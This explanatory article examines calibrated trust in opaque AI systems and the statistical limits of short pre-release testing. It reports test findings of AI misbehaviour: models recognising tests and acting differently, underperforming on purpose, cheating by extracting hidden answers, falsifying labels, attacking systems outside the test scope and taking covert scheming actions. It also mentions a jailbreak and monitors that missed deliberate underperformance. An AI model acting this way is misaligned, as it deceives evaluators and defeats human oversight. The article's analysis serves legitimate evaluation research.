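# Calibrating public trust in AI systems that are opaque and little tested before release

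## What calibrated trust means

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what a machine can do. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s while studying people who worked alongside autopilots, plant controllers and early computerised decision aids. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, diagnostic software and driverless cars. A person with calibrated trust relies on a system for tasks it does well, and checks its output or does without it for tasks it does badly.

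Calibrating trust in current AI systems is hard because nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how the systems arrive at particular outputs, and because testing before release is often short, narrow or unlike real use. People therefore have to decide how far to depend on a system when they have little evidence about it.

### Trust, reliance, reliability and trustworthiness

Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner has a headache and asks a chatbot whether she can safely take ibuprofen. The combination raises the risk of bleeding. Her *trust* is her willingness to depend on the chatbot even though a wrong answer could hurt her. Her *reliance* is what she does with the answer, such as taking the ibuprofen or not. *Reliability* is how often the chatbot answers questions of this kind correctly under stated conditions. *Trustworthiness* includes reliability and anything else about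 the system or the company that runs it that would justify trusting it for this use, such as whether the company corrects errors that users report.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust is still among the most cited, is the source of the distinction between trust and reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and other things affect it too. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes too long. The woman with the headache may have little faith in the chatbot but follow its advice because the pharmacy is shut.

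Experiments have found the same gap between what people think of a system and whether they rely on it. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, which helped them judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it. They also cite a preprint whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about as much after advice from either. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for records of behaviour. Much of the literature still blurs the distinction between stated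 trust and behaviour, and Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust" in it.

Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI. They argue that trust requires a trustee with good will or a sense of obligation, and software has neither, so people can only rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as social agents, whatever the systems are. The objection has some value as a warning, since talk of trusting a chatbot can draw attention away from the company responsible for it. But calibration is still a problem whenever someone's willingness to depend on a thing can be higher or lower than the thing deserves.

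### Matching the level of trust to capability

Lee and See draw calibration as a graph, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, where people rely on the automation when it fails. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. The area below the diagonal is undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust"), which leads to disuse. For example, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

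Trust needs to do more than match capability on average, and Lee and See add two further properties. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to its state at a particular time. Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 95 in 100 questions about common pairs of drugs and 55 in 100 about rare ones. A user asks both kinds equally often and expects it to be right 75 times in 100 on each. Her expectation matches its average accuracy exactly, but she undertrusts it on the common pairs and overtrusts it on the rare ones, where she probably has the least knowledge of her own to fall back on.

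### Contracts, and trust that is right by luck

The graph's trust axis does not specify what the person trusts the system to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that trust in an AI system is always trust that some contract will hold, where a contract is any stated or implied commitment about how the system will behave in a given context. The woman with the headache may be trusting the chatbot to be correct about drug interactions, to keep her medical details private and to admit when it does not know. A system can keep one of these contracts and break another. Problems arise when a user assumes a contract that the developer never meant to uphold, for instance because the user has not read terms of service that disclaim medical advice.

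Jacovi and colleagues formally define a model as trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A person trusts the model to that contract if she believes it is trustworthy and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Trust applies only when she sees a risk, so they dismiss experiments that simply ask people whether they trust a model on some trivial task.

Trusting a model to be correct can mean trusting it only on certain kinds of case. In one hypothetical example, a model sorts cases into two classes and gets half of them right, no better than chance. An explanation then shows that its errors cluster in certain kinds of case. The model's accuracy has not changed, but the user can now trust it on the other kinds. She needed a way to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, which an overall accuracy score does not provide.

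The paper's larger contribution is to define trust as *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would change if someone altered the model's ability to keep the contract. If the trust would not change, it is unwarranted, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. The user will often be right, because well-funded developers tend to buy both good interfaces and good models, but the interface does not make the predictions. Suppose the drug chatbot is right 90 times in 100, and two users correctly expect about 90. One trusts it because she likes the calm layout and clinical typeface. The other has compared several dozen of its answers with her pharmacist's, and keeps comparing them. Now the company replaces the model behind the same screen with a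 cheaper one that is right 60 times in 100. The second user soon notices and lowers her expectations, while the first still expects 90, because her trust had been correct only by luck. This danger is plausible. In a study by Ghassemi and others, which Jacovi and colleagues cite, an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

Jacovi and colleagues note that other writers use "calibrated" for what they call "warranted", but the distinction is useful. If a user's expectations rise and fall with a chatbot's performance but always sit 20 points above it, the user's trust is warranted but too high, so the level of trust and its cause need separate checks. To check the cause, the paper proposes measuring people's trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates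 how much of it was warranted. A single survey cannot show this because it measures trust only once, without changing the model.

Distrust is likewise warranted when it results from the system's inability to keep a contract. Jacovi and colleagues regard warranted distrust as useful because people who know where a system fails can still use it elsewhere.

Jacovi and colleagues exclude from their account trust that rests on confidence in the developer. They class it as indirect trust between people and hold that their definition of "warranted" does not apply to it. This restriction matters for public trust because a member of the public who has never examined a system often has little else to go on. The counterfactual question still makes sense in her case if we widen it to whether her trust would fall if the company became careless.

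### The gap as a number

The simplest formal version of calibration is a subtraction. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a chatbot that computes it during use. Let H be an estimate of the person's trust and M an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

Δ = H − M

and a tolerance τ (tau) marks how large a gap counts as a mismatch. If Δ is greater than τ, the person overtrusts the system. If Δ is less than −τ, the person undertrusts it. Anything between counts as calibrated. With H = 0.9, M = 0.6 and τ = 0.1, the gap is 0.3 and the user overtrusts.

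The difficulty is in measuring these terms. Ding and colleagues studied 15 participants for one session each on hiring, financial or legal tasks, and recorded 144 steps of interaction. Their prototype estimates both H and M indirectly. About 85% of the weight in H comes from whether the participant accepted each answer, and the rest comes from the participant's own ratings, so H mostly measures what Lee and See define as reliance rather than trust. Questionnaires have a different problem. Everett and colleagues point out that many trust scales ask both whether people trust a system and whether they think it is reliable, so the score mixes the attitude with the belief it is based on.

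M is no easier to measure. Ding and colleagues set its starting value at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general capability that doesn't show how well the model would do a particular legal task. The participants' starting values of H averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions began in "undertrust" before anyone had used the chatbot, although the participants had described themselves as fairly willing to trust it (5.0 out of 7 on average). After that, M changed only when a hidden observer judged that something good or bad had happened and entered a severity rating. Measuring M properly would require counting right and wrong answers on the task at hand, which is possible only if somebody knows the right answers.

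Researchers have to choose the tolerance, τ. Ding and colleagues set it between 0.06 and 0.08 after pilot runs, with the strictest value for legal work because they considered it the riskiest. The typical gap was about twice that size, so 103 of the 144 steps counted as mismatches. Legal sessions had the lowest share of mismatches. A gap of 0.07 has no fixed meaning, since nobody has shown that a difference of 0.1 in H is equivalent to a difference of 0.1 in M. The formula is still useful as a definition, because under it anyone who claims that people trust AI too much has to say what they measured for H and for M.

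### Attitudes to "AI" and reliance on one system

Many public statements about trust in AI don't specify a task. A citizen who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI is expressing a general attitude, which may reflect her views on jobs, surveillance, the companies involved and films she has seen. By contrast, a patient who acts on a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen is relying on one system for one task. Everett and colleagues suggest always replacing the question "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?", and surveys find that people's answers vary with the application.

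Only the patient's reliance on the chatbot can be compared directly with a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts at a stated task under stated conditions. If the chatbot gets 8 in 100 questions about drug interactions wrong, we can ask how often its users act on such answers without checking, and whether they check more on topics where it makes more mistakes. "AI" in general has no single task whose attempts could be counted. The term covers both satellite navigation and autonomous weapons, and an average failure rate across them would not describe any system that people use.

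It is hard to say how much general trust is right. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos, then surveyed 711 about facial recognition for police work and 227 about biometric payment. They wanted to find score ranges that would help other researchers interpret a standard trust questionnaire. They proposed that moderate to high trust is healthy, while "I trust it completely" may signal overtrust. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the respondents were judging hypothetical systems, which had no error rates to compare with their answers. The researchers therefore had to use their own judgement to decide where overtrust begins.

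Lee and See report that a person's general predisposition to trust has the most influence when a situation is ambiguous, and less as experience accumulates. It therefore matters most when people first encounter a new system. But this predisposition may not predict a person's trust in a particular case, since the two showed no reliable relationship in the research on trust between people that Lee and See review.

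### Opacity and pre-release testing

According to Jacovi and colleagues, warranted trust can arise in two ways. People may follow how a system reasons and find that it matches what they consider good reasoning on the task. Or they may judge the system by its results, as patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Opacity makes a system's reasoning harder to follow, and limited testing gives people fewer results to judge it by.

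Opacity is the inability of users, outsiders or developers to see why a system produced an output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates three sources of it:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a state keeps the workings of a system to itself. The maker of the drug chatbot may not publish what data it trained the model on.
- **Lack of expertise.** Most people cannot read code or a technical report, so publication alone would not help the woman with the headache.
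- **The form and scale of the model itself.** A machine-learning system adjusts a very large number of internal values during training, and no one writes the rule that links a question to its answer. An engineer with full access may still be unable to say why the chatbot called a combination safe.

Disclosure would reduce secrecy and education would reduce the lack of expertise, but neither would make the model itself intelligible. A good record of results on the task in question still gives users a principled basis for deciding when to rely on a system they do not understand. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that such users have no principled basis, but Lee and See took trust to be important precisely where full understanding is impractical. Users of an opaque system do have to depend more on its record, and at release most of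 that record has to come from tests.

Pre-release testing is all evaluation of a system before its intended users can use it. Developers and outside testers run the system on questions or cases with known answers, some of them chosen to probe one contract, such as equal treatment of different groups. They also ask experts to examine its behaviour. Records of real use, which Jacovi and colleagues consider the most representative evidence of how a system behaves, do not exist yet.

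## How much a limited test can prove

Outside testers often have only days or weeks with a new model. Their access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. The developer also decides which version they test and how much of the model's working they can see.

### Time and access for recent releases

The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers a few days for evaluations that had earlier taken weeks or months. According to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, which cites the newspaper, testing took less than a week for o3, a 2025 model, and six months or more for GPT-4 in 2023. The comparison is rough because the o3 figure comes from the newspaper's sources and the GPT-4 figure comes from OpenAI's own system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

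METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, has published a dated log of the two weeks in November 2025 that it spent on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR received an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions to find out whether the model had been trained in any way that would make the results misleading, and it took the answers as true without being able to check them.

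The version that outsiders test may not be the one the public gets. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a "universal jailbreak", a general way to get past the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own testing had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic has also used test evidence from unfinished versions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a check on 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, some of which came from two partially trained snapshots of the model.

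OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because the testing time was so short and partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested. AISI had "a limited amount of testing time" and did not finish testing how well people could monitor the model during long tasks.

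For other releases, the record does not show how long testing took. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI gave it for testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, including the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning, but does not give the duration of the work. OpenAI called the testing of the GPT-5.6 models its "most extensive evaluation period yet", but that phrase does not give the period's length. The index in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports with their dates, but not the time spent on testing. It shows that METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese models, which METR evaluated without the companies' involvement.

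Testers can run many trials in a short period by automating them. Apollo ran one simulated research task 30,000 times in its three days with Astra. But it covered only six test environments in all, so the lack of time probably limited variety and follow-up more than repetition.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a developer asks the drug chatbot 300 questions about drug interactions, and pharmacists find nothing wrong with the answers. How often might the chatbot still be wrong in use?

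Let *p* be its true failure rate, the chance that it gets a question of this kind wrong. If the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run is still possible when *p* is above zero, but it becomes less likely as *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

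(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 questions without an error with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

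A small failure rate matters more when many people use a system. At a million uses a day, a rate of 1% means 10,000 failures daily.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 10 |

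The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower. A chatbot that passes 300 questions may never fail, or it may give thousands of people a wrong answer every day, and the test can't show which is true.

The 95% means that if testers compute the bound this way for many systems, it will be too low for at most 5% of them on average. It does not by itself mean that there is a 95% chance that this chatbot's rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Someone who starts by treating every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely arrives at almost the same bound. On that assumption, after *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 300 clean trials, the chance of another 300 is about one half, and the chance of a day with a million uses and no failure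 is about 1 in 3,300.

To show that the chatbot meets a stricter standard of less than one wrong answer in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without an error. If one answer is wrong, the bound becomes about 4.7/*n* and the requirement rises to about 474,000 trials. A computer can generate that many answers cheaply, but somebody has to mark them. At two minutes each, marking 300,000 answers would take one pharmacist 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

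### Failure rates too low to test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft flight controls, where designers aim for around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without failure to support that figure. This would take about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines.

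Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem. A developer can have several teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But separate teams make some of the same mistakes, since some inputs are hard for everyone, and testing whether joint failures are rare enough takes about as long as testing the whole system. Developers can also extrapolate from the falling rate at which engineers find bugs, but that requires a model of the trend to hold far beyond the data. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not establish such low failure rates in any feasible time.

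Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock argued that developers and regulators needed other kinds of evidence as well as test driving, and rules that could adapt as knowledge grew, rather than concluding that driverless cars should stay off the road until then.

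Some of these obstacles are smaller for today's AI models, because software tasks take less time than road tests and many copies of a model can run at once. OpenAI gave Astra 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor rated the results for misbehaviour. None received the highest severity rating, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the conditions for the rule of three held, the upper bound on the rate of such ratings would be about 55 in a million tasks. That bound is far lower than a test of 300 cases could give, but the conditions are doubtful, and OpenAI cautions that use inside the company differs from use outside it.

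It takes far less testing to compare two models than to establish that either one has a very low rate of misbehavior. On the same 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results at the second-highest severity or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra does better on those tasks, as the monitor scores them. A buyer can use this to choose between the two models, even if nobody knows how often either would misbehave in her office.

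When tests are not enough to show whether a model is safe, evaluators also rely on background knowledge. In February 2025, METR judged that GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large-scale risks, but it said it based this mainly on its general understanding of current models. It did not think that its own tests and the results OpenAI had shared were enough to rule out all such risks. Relying on background knowledge is reasonable when a new model resembles older ones that people have used for years. It works less well when a model has new abilities, which is also when people most want to know whether it is safe.

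### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three is only as reliable as its assumptions. The first is that test cases resemble those the system will handle in use. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, suggest that unrealistic test scenarios may partly explain why systems often perform worse at work than in the laboratory. Researchers often start with simple or tidied data, especially in fields where the real records are confidential.

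Small differences in a test's instructions can greatly change its results. AISI placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. A tester who did 300 runs with only the more explicit wording would have had about a 30% chance of seeing no attack. Even many more runs without an attack would not have revealed the 12% rate under the other wording.

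Apollo found a similar effect in its simulated research task, in which Astra labeled data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, a rate of 0.17%. In 20,000 further runs the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, and Astra falsified none. Those runs put an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate, less than a tenth of the rate without the explanation. The bound may be right for prompts that include the explanation, but users who leave the explanation out should not rely on that bound.

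One remedy is to draw test cases from actual use, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks. A second model simulated the results of Astra's actions, and a third tried to tell the simulated sessions from the originals. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation was therefore fairly realistic, at least to the third model. But it could only replay tasks that people had given to earlier models, and users may give a more capable model different work.

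Developers can also find failures faster by choosing unusually hard cases. If failures are 100 times as common in the test set as in ordinary use, 3,000 clean trials on hard cases provide about as much evidence as 300,000 ordinary ones. But someone has to know the factor of 100, and the hard cases have to include every kind of failure that occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests around conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns readers not to take the resulting error rates as typical of real traffic.

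The formula also assumes that each trial is independent. Suppose the developer of the drug chatbot writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times. If the chatbot always gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the upper bound is 10% instead of 1%. Repeated runs of one scenario have the same weakness. In another test, OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted two services nearby that Astra had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked them, but OpenAI notes that this result is limited evidence about other tasks, however many times the test runs.

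Failures that share a cause also do more damage once a system is in use. Different pharmacists make different mistakes, so a second pharmacist will often catch the first one's error. But every copy of a chatbot has the same gaps, so if it is wrong about one pair of drugs, it may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about them, and asking it again will not help.

A clean result is only as reliable as the marking, and the automated monitors that mark many large tests miss some failures. METR used a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in which a model reasoned about deliberately underperforming. If a monitor misses 21% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 3.8/*n*, a tolerable increase. But when OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of the company's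 regular monitoring caught almost none of it. A clean record from such a monitor is almost no evidence that the behaviour is rare.

A test can also give false confidence if the model saw the questions in training, because it can recall the answers without having the ability being tested. Researchers call this contamination. A model that would get 70% of new questions right scores 82% if it has memorised the answers to 40% of the test. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to have trained directly on tasks much like those in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems. AISI warned that contamination may have inflated its estimate of how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers can reduce the risk by writing questions after training has finished, as OpenAI did for some of its Astra tests, or by keeping questions secret, although secrecy makes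 it harder for outsiders to check their quality.

Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. If the developer then changes the model, the count of clean trials starts again at zero, unless there is a good argument that the change could not have introduced new failures. Such an argument is hard to make for an opaque model. Engineers can rerun old tests, as OpenAI did to check that Astra resisted jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. This catches known failures that come back, but it may miss new ones. A model's name also does not reliably identify its version. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it first released.

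### Scores that measure something else

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, and it usually measures less than its name implies. HealthBench, which OpenAI uses to assess answers to health questions, awards points when an answer meets criteria on a list. Longer answers have more chances to meet them, so a model can gain points by writing more, even if patients would find a shorter answer more useful. OpenAI now adjusts for length. On the version for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the score still does not measure what percentage of the advice is safe to follow.

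How a test treats refusals can change its conclusion. One of OpenAI's tests uses 60 multiple-choice questions to find out whether a model has the practical knowledge needed to create a biological weapon. OpenAI compares the score with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, below the baseline, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. That score therefore reflects both the model's knowledge and its refusals. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used this deliberately cautious upper limit to judge the danger, because somebody might find a way round the refusals.

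METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much such choices can change a result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, above 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it discarded them. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests and to distinguish tests from real use.

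Faulty tests can also make a system look worse than it is. METR examined the tasks that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed and found that some were ambiguous or depended on tools the model did not have. Excluding seven such tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure was biased because it had checked only failed tasks for faults.

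### Uneven ability across similar tasks

With people, a test of a few tasks is often a fair guide to the rest, because ability tends to carry over from one task to the next. An accountant who can handle a difficult tax return, for example, can usually handle an easy one. Ability carries over less predictably in AI models, so the same kind of test is a weaker guide to what they can do.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Management consultants who used AI worked faster and better on many consulting tasks. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one complex managerial task beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those without it. The model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and current models might well solve that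 task. The result is still relevant because the consultants could not tell from the task that the AI would fail at it.

Newer models' abilities are uneven in other areas. In November 2025, METR noted that AI agents could solve many coding problems that take a person an hour but could also make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image.

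The differences can be just as large within one field. OpenAI tested Astra on two sets of questions about finding faults in laboratory work. On 322 virology questions it scored 56%, above OpenAI's 31% baseline for an expert at the 80th percentile. On 108 questions about common laboratory protocols it scored 41%, below the equivalent expert baseline of 54%. The gap remains when OpenAI counts refusals as correct. Some of it may come from the format, since the virology questions offered statements to choose from and the protocol questions required a written answer. But format also varies in real use, and a laboratory that had seen only the virology result would probably expect too much of Astra's help with ordinary protocols.

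Konrad and colleagues conclude that permission to use a model should be limited to a specific use. That would require much more testing. By the rule of three, the developer of the drug chatbot would need about 300 clean trials for each of 50 classes of drug, or 15,000 in all, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% in every class. If it tests questions in proportion to how often people ask them, most of the trials will concern common drugs, and the evidence will be weakest for rare combinations.

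## Why a model may behave differently in use than in tests

Even if the developer of the drug chatbot ran 300 clean trials for every class of drug, the trials would show only how the chatbot answers test questions. Its users may word their questions differently, leave out facts or argue with the answer. The *evaluation gap* is the difference between what tests before release show and how a system performs or behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues count it among the main technical obstacles to managing AI risks, because these test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be.

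A model may behave differently in use partly because some tests measure the wrong thing. On a multiple-choice test, a model can often reach the right option by a shortcut that would not help it with an open question. Standard tests can also miss changes in behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In another study they cite, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Testers also can't foresee every use, and rewording a harmful request sometimes gets it past safeguards that worked in tests.

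These studies show that the gap exists but give little evidence of how large it usually is. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and repeatedly finds that systems with strong benchmark scores were not reliably useful. In some deployments, a good average hid failures among particular groups, such as novice users. A collection of disappointing cases can't show how often a good score does predict good service.

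Better questions and more varied test cases would considerably narrow the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in use. They may not help when a model behaves differently because it is being tested.

### Models that recognise tests

Test recognition is when a model detects that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Tests often look unlike ordinary use, since many are formatted like exams and others put the model in an improbable situation. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will look safer than it is. A model can also perform worse in a test than it would in use. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower on tests of ability after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

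Some models mention in their answers or written reasoning that they may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several published measurements. Anthropic found such statements in roughly 9% of transcripts from one test of Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-research benchmark and obtained some answers without doing the research the benchmark was meant to measure.

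A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has developed a method that translates a model's internal activity into English. It applied the method to a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the translations showed signs of test recognition 16% of the time, although Claude never explicitly said so. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures of about 26% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of coding problems, and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

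These percentages are less exact than they look. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach also reports the 26% figure, but warns that the translations can contain false claims and need independent confirmation. The comparison with real conversations also mixes the difference between tests and real use with the difference between coding and the many other things people use a chatbot for. A fairer comparison would be between coding tests and real coding work. Most importantly, Anthropic's figures do not show whether Claude behaved differently when it recognised a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that nobody measured recognition and behaviour together under matched conditions.

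OpenAI and Apollo Research found more direct evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims through covert actions. The trained models took fewer covert actions in tests but were also more aware that they might be in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced it. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore depend on the models recognising the tests. The experiment doesn't show how often the models would take covert actions in real use, because even the runs with this reasoning suppressed were tests.

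### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define a quantity for the difference that matters here. Take one set of tasks and one kind of behaviour. Let P_T be the rate of that behaviour when the model gets the tasks under test-like conditions, and P_D the rate when it gets them under conditions like ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

For bad behaviour, a negative differential means that the model misbehaves more in use than in tests. Each kind of behaviour has its own differential, so a model may be equally accurate in both settings but more deceptive in one. The definition doesn't assume a particular cause or require the model to be aware of anything. AISI, for instance, measured how far a model tells people what they want to hear, and found a difference of 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. A test that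 used only one phrasing could mislead people even if the model never recognised it as a test.

An average score cannot reveal the differential between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. Suppose testers give two chatbots the same questions about drugs, half laid out as an exam and half as ordinary chats. Chatbot A gets 95% of the exam questions and 75% of the chat questions right, while Chatbot B gets 85% of each. Both average 85%, but the differential is 20 points for A and zero for B. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove the general point with two imaginary models. One always shows a behaviour in tests and never in use, and the other shows it half the time in both.

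If all the questions in a test look like an exam, adding more of them makes the estimate of P_T more precise but leaves P_D unknown. The 3/*n* bound likewise applies only to P_T. To estimate the difference between them, testers have to repeat the tasks under realistic conditions and report the two results separately.

The differential can reverse the conclusion of a safety test. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in use. Suppose other evidence puts the differential at minus 20 percentage points. Then

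P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The model passes the test but, in use, schemes two and a half times as often as the limit allows. The test result was only 5 points under the limit, so the claim would fail if the model schemed over 5 points more often in use than in the test.

Test recognition alone could produce a differential of minus 20 points only if the model recognised at least 20% of the tests. If Anthropic's method caught every case of recognition in the destructive-coding test, recognition could have hidden at most 16 points of misbehaviour there. That would require Claude to have otherwise misbehaved in every test it recognised, which seems unlikely. The true effect could be much smaller, or zero.

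Some safety claims survive a differential better than others:

| Claim based on a test | What remains of it if behaviour differs in use |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | It stands for the test conditions, since one clear instance is enough, but it gives no rate for ordinary use |
| The model does this no more often in use than in the test | It stands if evidence shows that the test provokes the behaviour more than ordinary use does |
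| The model does this in 5% of cases | It becomes a rough guide, or a limit on one side if the direction of the difference is known |
| The model does this in fewer than 10% of cases | It fails if the differential is larger than the margin between the test result and the limit |

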